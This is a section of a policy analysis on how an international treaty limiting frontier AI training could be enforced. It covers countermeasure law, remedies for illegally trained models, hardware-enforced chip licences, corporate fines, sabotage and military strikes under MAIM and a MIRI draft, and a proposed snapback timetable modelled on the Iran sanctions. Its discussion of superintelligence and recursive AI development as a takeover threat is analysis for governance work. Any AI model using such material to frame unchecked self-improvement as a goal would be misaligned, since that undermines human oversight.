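### What the law of countermeasures allows

General international law also limits these responses. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. These articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law.

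A state may respond to a violation with retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as refusing visas or stopping aid that it never owed. A countermeasure would normally be illegal, but the violator's own breach excuses it. Ending a voluntary programme of shared AI services would be retorsion, while closing a market that a trade agreement guarantees would need a legal excuse, either as a countermeasure or under the agreement's security exceptions.

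An injured state may take countermeasures only to bring the violator back into compliance and obtain reparation, so purely punitive countermeasures are unlawful. The state must first call on the violator to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. As far as possible, they must leave the injured state able to resume its own obligations later, and they must end when the violator has met its obligations.

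This is a problem because punitive measures should deter best. The parties can largely avoid it by writing the penalties into the agreement. A state that has agreed in advance to give up half its chips after a significant breach cannot easily call the demand illegal. Written penalties would also help in an agreement with many members. The Commission left open whether states not injured by a breach may take countermeasures, so uninjured members might otherwise doubt their right to join in.

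### When the forbidden model already exists

The law on reparation gives priority to restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. For a model trained in breach, the nearest equivalent is deletion. This has some domestic precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. But a state that has broken a treaty to get a model has a much stronger motive to keep a copy than a company does, and inspectors still have no reliable way to verify that every copy is gone.

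Even if the violator deleted the model completely, its researchers would remember which methods worked, and they might already have used the model's answers to train a smaller one. The injured parties should still demand deletion, since it removes the easily accessible copies and makes any later use of the model a new breach. They also need remedies that work if a copy survives.

One such remedy is to limit the chips on which the violator can run the model. A copy of the model is easy to hide, but serving it to millions of users or running thousands of copies to do research takes a large cluster. Monitoring the violator's clusters more closely, or requiring the violator to surrender some of them, would therefore make the model less useful to the violator. It would not prevent small-scale use, which may be enough for some cyberattacks.

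Another remedy is to make the violator share the model with the parties it injured. This removes the violator's lead without requiring proof that the model was deleted. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of controlled deployment in which other states could run a shared model privately on secure chips but could not extract its parameters or remove its safeguards, and the state that supplied the model could not later withdraw it. Sharing fits Daley's agreement, where the injury is a surprise lead. It would be a poor remedy under the MIRI draft because it would give more parties access to a dangerous model.

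The parties could also make the violator lose time. In the earlier example, a secret run gave the violator a lead of nearly four months. The others could require it to switch off its 100,000 chips for at least that long. At $2 per chip-hour, the lost computing would be worth almost $600 million, compared with about $110 million for the run itself. This would leave the violator worse off commercially, but to catch up, the others would still have to train a model of their own during those four months.

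These remedies are second best to stopping the training run, which is why Daley wants a rapid challenge process and monitoring that continues during training. Chips that stop working unless they have permission might allow an even faster response.

### Enforcement built into chips

The simplest version is a licence that expires. A chip runs at full speed only while it holds a current licence, signed with a cryptographic key. It slows down or stops when the licence expires, so nobody has to find the chip or send it a signal. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would help with chips that a government says it has lost. The authorities could refuse to renew the licences, which would make the chips useless to anyone who had hidden them.

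Chips could also enforce the rules themselves. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a secure "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The chip might then block training above a set amount of compute unless the model had passed certain safety checks, and it would accept new rules only if all or most of the member states had signed them. It may not be entirely possible to write a program that can tell dangerous computations from harmless ones. Malicious use, for instance, often depends on what people do with the results.

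A third version gives each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use this power often. They think it would mainly give a country that is falling behind some leverage to make the leading country slow down or share its technology. The MIRI draft similarly allows the Executive Council to deactivate chips remotely if inspectors cannot verify how the chips are being used.

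A shut-off would be a very fast penalty that is easy to reverse and places little burden on those who impose it. The main objection is that it gives a rival power over a country's economy. Banks, hospitals and perhaps armed forces will depend on these chips, and a government could withhold licences during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if one bloc designed the licensing system, it could build in flaws that let it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

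Under one proposed safeguard, each bloc would build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Under another, the chips would always allow small clusters and workloads that the authorities had already approved, so a shut-off would stop new training without closing hospitals. A third would let a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone lost the use of a chip.

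That last safeguard doesn't work between two parties. If either signature is enough, the violator can license its own chips, and if both are required, each government can block the other's chips by refusing to sign. A third signatory could resolve this, but both governments would have to trust it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a weaker arrangement in which the monitor sees every licence but cannot refuse one. This would help expose hidden clusters without letting either government block the other's chips. It is probably the more realistic starting point for the United States and China.

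Enforcing rules through the chips themselves has another drawback. If one side secretly learned to bypass the restrictions, its rival's chips would still be restricted when the cheating was discovered. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone may be more stable, because the injured side could respond immediately.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that sufficiently secure chips were two to five years away, although retrofitting existing chips might then take only one or two more years. Current security features have a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

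The current debate in Washington is about a much more modest proposal, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported AI chips to prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these measures "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the department could choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chips. In November Congress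 was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

### Penalties on companies

The penalties described so far fall on states, but companies carry out most large training runs. An agreement binds these companies through national law. Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each party to punish its own researchers and organisations for restricted research, with penalties that are proportionate and heavy enough to deter, but it gives no figures. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures, and suggest that some penalties may need to be severe.

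The EU AI Act gives an idea of the scale of penalties in existing AI law. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. The Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices such as social scoring, reach 7% or €35 million. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Failure to notify is perhaps the closest equivalent in current law to an undeclared training run. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

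California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is much milder. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish required documents, make certain false statements, fail to report a safety incident or ignore their own safety framework. Neither law forbids a training run because of its size.

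A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $110 million at $2 an hour. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is less than 1% of that, so a company that wanted to break a training limit could treat it as a small fee. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million under the EU's 3% rule, which is more than the run would cost. Even that might not deter a company that expected the model to earn billions. A start-up with little revenue would risk only €15 million. To deter forbidden training, governments would probably need to add the loss of the model, a ban on using large clusters, and criminal liability for the managers who approved the run.

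A state is not automatically responsible for a company's breach, but under the International Law Commission's articles it is responsible if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts the conduct as its own. A state can also break its own duty to prevent or stop a run, even if it had no part in the decision to start one. How much a state must do to prevent a run depends on the agreement, and the MIRI draft does not specify this.

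Negotiators could set a more practical test, under which the company alone would be responsible for a breach if the government reported it within, say, three days of learning about it, stopped the run, gave inspectors the evidence and imposed at least a minimum penalty. If the government failed to take any one of these steps, the other parties could hold it responsible too. The minimum penalty matters because governments have reasons to be lenient. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An American administration might be just as reluctant to cripple a laboratory that its armed forces rely on. Any official use of the forbidden model should also make the government responsible for the breach, since it could otherwise fine the company $1 million and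 keep the model for itself.

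## Sabotage and military force as a stated consequence

Penalties short of force leave a determined violator time to finish a forbidden training run. A government that ignores sanctions and keeps its chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s in about three weeks. Article XII of the MIRI draft therefore lets other states stop the work themselves through "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

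### What Article XII allows

A party may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or any other actor is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the draft's rules on training, chips or research. The target doesn't have to be a party to the agreement. Refusing to admit challenge inspectors does not by itself justify force, because the article on inspections is not among those whose breach can justify it.

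The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the party must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. It must publish a statement of the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the party itself decides the threat has passed. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a party that went too far.

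In return, the parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. This promise also binds the target if it is a party. For example, if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in accordance with Article XII, China would have agreed in advance not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave threats of sabotage or military force implicit. They wrote theirs down because they consider it central to the agreement and think it will deter better if everyone understands it. A written threat can also include limits to prevent abuse.

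Those limits are weaker than they look. Under the draft, sanctions and diplomacy are expected to come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Sanctions take months and a forbidden run may take days or weeks, so the exception could cover most cases. A party also doesn't have to wait for a finding before it acts. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for settling disputes will persuade parties to wait, but they accept that no agreement can compel them to.

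The review has the same voting problem as the findings, since the United States or China could probably block criticism of its own strike. The If Anyone Builds It version again avoids the problem through majority voting, and its council reports to a conference of all the parties.

The trigger is also very sensitive. Because the draft presumes intent, credible evidence of an unauthorised run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would satisfy the first condition for an airstrike. The only remaining limit would be that force must be "necessary and proportionate", and the draft defines neither term. Negotiators could reserve force for significant breaches that are still in progress. This would rule out strikes over small overruns and strikes that come too late to prevent anyone from copying the model.

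### Whether self-defence law covers it

The draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article 2(4) otherwise forbids using or threatening force against another state. A training run is not an armed attack, so the draft's claim depends on whether a state may defend itself before an armed attack occurs.

Governments and lawyers have argued for decades about when the right of self-defence begins. The narrowest reading is that it begins only once an attack has begun. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, and usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837. British forces had destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada, and the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no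 choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Preventive force, used against a danger that might develop later, has much less support. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2004 a UN panel on collective security advised states facing a serious but distant threat to take their evidence to the Council instead.

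Most Protective Actions would be preventive. The draft's ban starts at less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model people have used for years, so a run slightly over the limit is hard to describe as an imminent attack. The argument for imminence is stronger if experts expect a run to produce superintelligence within weeks. Some lawyers would call a threat imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it, and such a run could meet that test.

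Consent might provide a second legal basis for the draft's use of force. A state may allow foreign forces to act on its territory, and a party to the draft has arguably agreed to limited strikes in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still hold if the government objected at the time of a strike, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Unless the Security Council authorises force, the legal case for it is weakest against states outside the agreement, such as a small country that hosts an unregulated laboratory, because they have not consented.

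### Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage would arise without any treaty. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, possibly including nuclear-armed ones. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, so they would disrupt the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none should gain from a bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

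*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several detailed critiques of the idea. Much of the disagreement is about what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that developers will approach full automation gradually, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by contrasting this gradual progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable.

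Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, recursive AI development would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would prompt a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

This is a fair reply about ambiguity, but it doesn't address gradual progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of such a feedback loop. If so, developers are approaching the line in the way MIRI expected. *Refining MAIM* recommends earlier limits that outsiders can monitor, such as limits on chipmaking or concentrations of computing power. Its author, David Abecassis, later co-wrote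 the MIRI draft, whose compute thresholds are limits of this kind.

Monitoring matters just as much without a treaty, because a government has to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips, meant for a national cloud service, for a superintelligence project. A government could also miss a real advance. In January 2025, the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, even though they had been watching China's AI industry closely.

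Under MAIM, a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government must already be able to see some of its rival's work before it can make a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept verification. That may be true, but it makes MAIM more a way to reach an agreement than a replacement for one.

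### How much sabotage would achieve

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a large project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. They can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never halted it.

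The delay depends on how many chips survive. The calculation assumes that an attack comes at the start of the three-week run on 100,000 H100s and that the violator can link the surviving chips. It excludes repair time.

| Share of chips disabled | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 23 days |
| 11% | 26 days |
| 50% | 47 days |
| 90% | Nearly 8 months |

The 11% comes from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. According to MIRI, it probably affected only that share of the machines it could have reached. Disabling a similar share of AI chips would delay the violator by three days. Disabling 90% would cause a seven-month delay, which is longer than the lead of nearly four months in the earlier example, but it would require access to almost every site.

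Hendrycks and Khoja think such access is realistic. Frontier data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take money and time that its developers need for research. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project, because it slows the rival and shows how seriously others take the danger.

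Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that trying would risk nuclear war. Even a cyberattack might carry that risk, because a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

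Mazarr and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that nobody can identify reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce this risk with an escalation ladder, an agreed order of steps starting with covert interference, so that the target has a chance to back down. The ladder works only if its lower steps remain effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

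### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents for Article XII, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. It is an awkward precedent because Article XII requires a public statement, and neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Iran also continued to enrich uranium.

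In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant only a day before the war, and the IAEA has still not inspected it or confirmed its exact location, i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), which gives no details of the damage.

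The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left the IAEA knowing much less about the uranium Iran had already enriched. The agency's last estimate of the stockpile was 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. By September 2026 it could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60% uranium-235, so the stockpile could contain about 265 kg of that isotope, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

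As of late November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, even though UN sanctions had returned through the snapback procedure in September 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), which adds that Iran cited its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation blamed the victim for a disruption the attackers had caused (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

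Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, so the strikes don't explain all the lost access. Nobody knows what Iran would have built without the strikes. Still, the case suggests that force can destroy equipment and make verification worse at the same time.

The problem would probably be worse for AI, because copies of a finished model are much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. A strike is useful mainly during the training run, or to limit how widely the violator can use the model.

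The threat of force may also discourage states from declaring their chips. A register of declared sites helps inspectors but also gives an attacker a list of targets. Mazarr recommends that the United States instead disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure so that no rival could gain from attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors using resilience to discourage attack. Hardening and spare capacity are compatible with inspections, but an agreement that depends on counting chips cannot let its parties hide them.

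### Weak states and nuclear powers

Force is most plausible against a state with few data centres, no nuclear weapons and no powerful protector. A coalition led by the United States and China could cut off its chip supply, sabotage its clusters and, if that failed, destroy them with little fear of retaliation. But Iran still refuses inspectors access after two bombing campaigns. To get lasting compliance rather than a delay, the coalition would need to offer the state something in return for letting inspectors back in.

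Against the United States or China, a threat of force is hard to believe for most of the breaches an agreement would need to deter. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for clear evidence that the rival's AI systems were improving themselves rapidly. To avoid permanent inferiority, a government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

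Covert sabotage fits badly with Article XII, though it might fill part of the gap. A secret operation has no public statement, so the victim cannot tell whether the attacker's aims are limited. The promise not to retaliate also covers only actions that meet the article's conditions. Even for those actions, the promise would be hard to keep, because a president whose country had just lost a data centre to foreign missiles would be under great pressure to respond, whatever an earlier government had signed.

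Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In a verification agreement, they could limit this promise to declared clusters that inspectors can enter. Each country would then have a reason to declare its chips, because hidden clusters would remain unprotected. India and Pakistan, which are also nuclear-armed rivals, set a precedent in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of the protected sites every January.

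## Automatic and discretionary triggers, and withdrawal

When the Executive Council in the MIRI draft finds a violation, it "can take actions" against the violator. It can also do nothing, because Article XI sets no particular penalty for any breach. These consequences are discretionary, meaning that somebody has to decide on them after the breach. An automatic consequence, by contrast, takes effect under the agreement's terms unless somebody acts to stop it.

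Automatic consequences are more credible than discretionary ones because an injured government reluctant to respond only has to let the penalty take effect. The violator therefore gains little by encouraging that government to hesitate.

Discretion lets governments allow for circumstances that the drafters didn't foresee. With the error rates in the earlier example, a penalty that followed automatically from two independent alarms would fall on an innocent party about one time in eight. Automatic penalties would also discourage the early, confidential talks that Mayhew and colleagues recommend, since a government that admitted a small mistake would trigger its own punishment. But loosely worded discretion can cause disputes. After Resolution 1441 threatened Iraq with "serious consequences" in 2002, governments disagreed over whether carrying out the threat required another vote.

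An agreement can also mix the two, so that parties choose whether to start a penalty but the procedure that follows is automatic. The best-known example is the snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

### The reversed veto

Under that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 put the relief into effect by ending the Council's earlier sanctions resolutions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on continuing the relief instead of on restoring the sanctions.

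1. **The complaint.** A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers then get another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The commission has five more days to consider that opinion, which makes 35 days in all unless the participants agree to extend the talks.
2. **The notification.** If the complaint is still unresolved, the participant can notify the Security Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". Nobody else has to share the belief, and the resolution doesn't define the phrase.
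3. **The vote.** The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. **The default.** If the Council doesn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would continue the relief, and a permanent member that opposes the sanctions cannot use its veto to block their return.

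However, using the snapback was likely to end the agreement, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. The snapback was therefore a poor response to anything but a very serious breach.

The snapback also depended on who counted as a participant. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to start the snapback in August 2020. In a legal argument circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed a "fixed right" to do so because Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant, regardless of its later actions on the deal. Most Council members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and the Council took no action.

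### Using it in 2025

By 2025 there was little doubt that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises what the IAEA had verified since February 2021. Iran had enriched uranium to as much as 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted 202.8 kg.

Britain, France and Germany (the "E3") still waited until 28 August 2025 to notify the Council, four and a half years after Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments and 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. They had kept the snapback as a threat, and that summer they offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The expiry date finally forced them to choose between triggering the snapback and losing the power to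 do so.

The resolution to continue the relief failed without a veto on 19 September because it got only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the date as 28 September, which is the date in Greenwich Mean Time.

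Russia and China disputed the procedure from the start. In an August letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Russia argued that the process had to begin with a referral under the deal's dispute mechanism. The E3 replied that they had activated the mechanism in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it the same day. Russia answered that the joint commission had never decided to activate it and that the participants had reached no consensus. Russia and Iran also argued that the E3 had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not complain about Iran's breaches.

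The E3 have the stronger procedural argument, because requiring everyone's agreement to start the mechanism would have restored the veto that the negotiators had tried to remove. The argument about the E3's own conduct is harder to dismiss, because Resolution 2231 doesn't settle whether a participant in breach loses the right to complain. In October, Russia, China and Iran added that every provision of the resolution had expired on the 18th, and that the Council's consideration of the issue had ended at the same time. The E3 rejected this because the old sanctions had already returned.

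These objections did not stop the sanctions from returning, but they affected enforcement. The snapback revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions and report violations. The Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but the Council, which has to approve them by consensus, never did, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, and Associated Press (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. A year after the snapback, the committee that oversees the sanctions was still inactive. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that the two countries opposed an attempt to revive it in September 2026, a day after the IAEA's Board had voted to refer Iran to the Council.

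On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to extend the mandate of the Iran sanctions panel, which had 11 votes in favour. Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired and that even the meeting had no legal basis, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The American delegate accused both countries of trying to hide their dealings with Iran. The sanctions formally remain in force. Western governments may set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024.

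The reversed veto worked as intended, but it covered only one decision. Appointing the experts and renewing their mandate still required the cooperation of countries that regarded the procedure as void. Iran had not returned to compliance by late 2026, but this is weak evidence about automatic sanctions in general, because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites before the snapback and a second war followed.

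### Three other designs

In December 2017 the Security Council tried to commit itself in advance to punishing North Korea. Resolution 2397 capped the country's imports at 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. If North Korea carried out another nuclear test or launched an intercontinental-range missile, the resolution said, the Council "will take action to restrict further" its petroleum imports.

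North Korea resumed such launches in 2022. That May, the United States proposed cutting the two caps by a quarter, to 3 million and 375,000 barrels. Thirteen Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The trigger in Resolution 2397 was clear enough, but the Council had promised only to act. It had not set the size of the cut, and it still had to pass a new resolution. If the caps had been written to fall by a quarter 30 days after a launch unless the Council voted otherwise, Russia and China would have needed nine votes and the consent of the other permanent members to prevent the cut.

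Part III of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, but France and Italy stayed out of it. Under Article 21, if one of the three thought that new construction by any other country "materially affected" its security, it could exceed its own limits without anyone's approval. It had to tell the other two how much more it would build and why, and they could then increase the same category in proportion.

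To use this clause, a government needed only its own judgement and the money and shipyards to act on it. The proportionate increase was a safeguard, because a party that invoked the clause on a pretext would gain little over the other two. The replacement treaty of 1936 had similar clauses. Britain, France and the United States used them in 1938 to raise their own battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above the lower limit.

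Like any response that matches a rival's training run, such a clause would suit Daley's agreement much better than the MIRI draft.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Its members later agreed that for each tonne a country emitted over its limit, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. The country had 100 days after the expert review of its emissions to buy allowances from others. If the members' enforcement branch then established that the country was still over its limit, the branch had no choice about the size of the deduction.

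The rule depended on reliable counts of emissions, which expert teams reviewed, and on the violator accepting a limit for the next period. A country could negotiate a looser limit to absorb the deduction, or refuse a new limit. The rule's legal force was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences and the members had adopted the rule by an ordinary decision.

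| Design | What sets it off | What follows without a new vote | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2231 (2015) | One participant's complaint | The old sanctions return after 30 days | States that will enforce the sanctions, and monitors in place |
| Resolution 2397 (2017) | A nuclear test or long-range missile launch | Nothing | No veto |
| London Naval Treaty (1930) | A party's view that outsiders' ships threaten it | That party may build more, and the others may match it | Money, shipyards and prompt notice |
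| Kyoto Protocol rule | A finding of excess emissions | A deduction of 1.3 tonnes per excess tonne | Reliable counts, and a violator that accepts another limit |

A deduction for AI would require each party to have a yearly budget of training computation, which the MIRI draft doesn't provide. It might work for small overruns, but it would not deter a government that wanted one powerful model now and cared little about next year's budget.

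### A snapback for an AI agreement

A snapback is possible only if the two governments have suspended some measures as part of the agreement, such as American controls on chip exports and Chinese restrictions on rare-earth metals. The terms below are illustrative and would apply only to significant breaches, so that the parties could still handle lesser ones by discussion.

- **Who may start it.** Any party that has not given notice of withdrawal may do so, which avoids the American argument of 2020. A complainant's own breaches are no defence for the accused, who can file a separate complaint about them.
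- **What it may complain about.** The complainant must point to an event that technical staff can check within a day. It might be that inspectors were still outside a site when the 24-hour deadline passed, that they found a large undeclared cluster, or that a developer kept training after an order to stop.
- **The deadline.** Training at the named site stops on the first day after the complaint. If the breach continues, the suspended trade restrictions return on the fifth.
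- **Who can stop it.** The complainant can withdraw the complaint. So can a majority of a three-member technical panel reject it, but only by deciding that the event did not happen. Each side names one member of the panel before any dispute and the two choose the third.
- **How it ends.** The restrictions lift when inspectors confirm that the violator has met a list of conditions. They lapse after 180 days unless the complainant shows that the breach continues. A complaint made before the agreement expires remains valid afterwards.

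The panel replaces the Council vote, which the accused could block. The parties should appoint the panel and the inspectors when the agreement begins, and keep them in office until their successors take over. Otherwise a party could leave the posts empty, as happened with the experts on Iran. For the first event on the list, each party would also need the right to demand an inspection without the Council's approval.

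A government could misuse these terms to halt a rival's lawful training. Requiring a checkable event makes this harder, and the complainant could pay for the lost computing if the panel rejects the complaint. Idling 100,000 chips for five days would cost $24 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is a small sum to a government, so a party whose complaints repeatedly failed should also temporarily lose the right to make them.

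The table shows why the timetable must be much shorter than Iran's. It uses the 23-day run of 10^26 FLOP from earlier sections and assumes the other side discovers it on day 10.

| Procedure | First measure | Trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2231, with the 35 days of talks | None | Day 75, more than seven weeks after the run ends |
| Resolution 2231, without the talks | None | Day 40, 17 days after the run ends |
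| MIRI draft, after asking for clarification | Inspectors enter on day 16 at the earliest | No deadline |
| The terms above | Training stops on day 11 | Day 15 |

Under the last timetable, the violator has completed just under half of the run when it has to stop. A smaller run leaves less time to intervene. The hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need only about 12 days, so a complaint on day 10 would stop the run a day before it finished.

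Restoring the trade restrictions on day 15 wouldn't prevent the run either, because export controls work slowly. They are meant to make the violator regret the run. The order to stop training might prevent it, and works best at declared sites, where inspectors can disconnect the cables between machines. At a hidden site the violator could ignore the order, but that would be a second breach, and easier to prove than the first.

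Even then, officials have to carry out the automatic part. A president could decline to enforce the restored export controls, as Russia and China declined to recognise the sanctions on Iran. National laws passed along with the agreement could reduce this risk by restoring the controls when the panel issues its certificate, without a further government order.

### Leaving instead of complying

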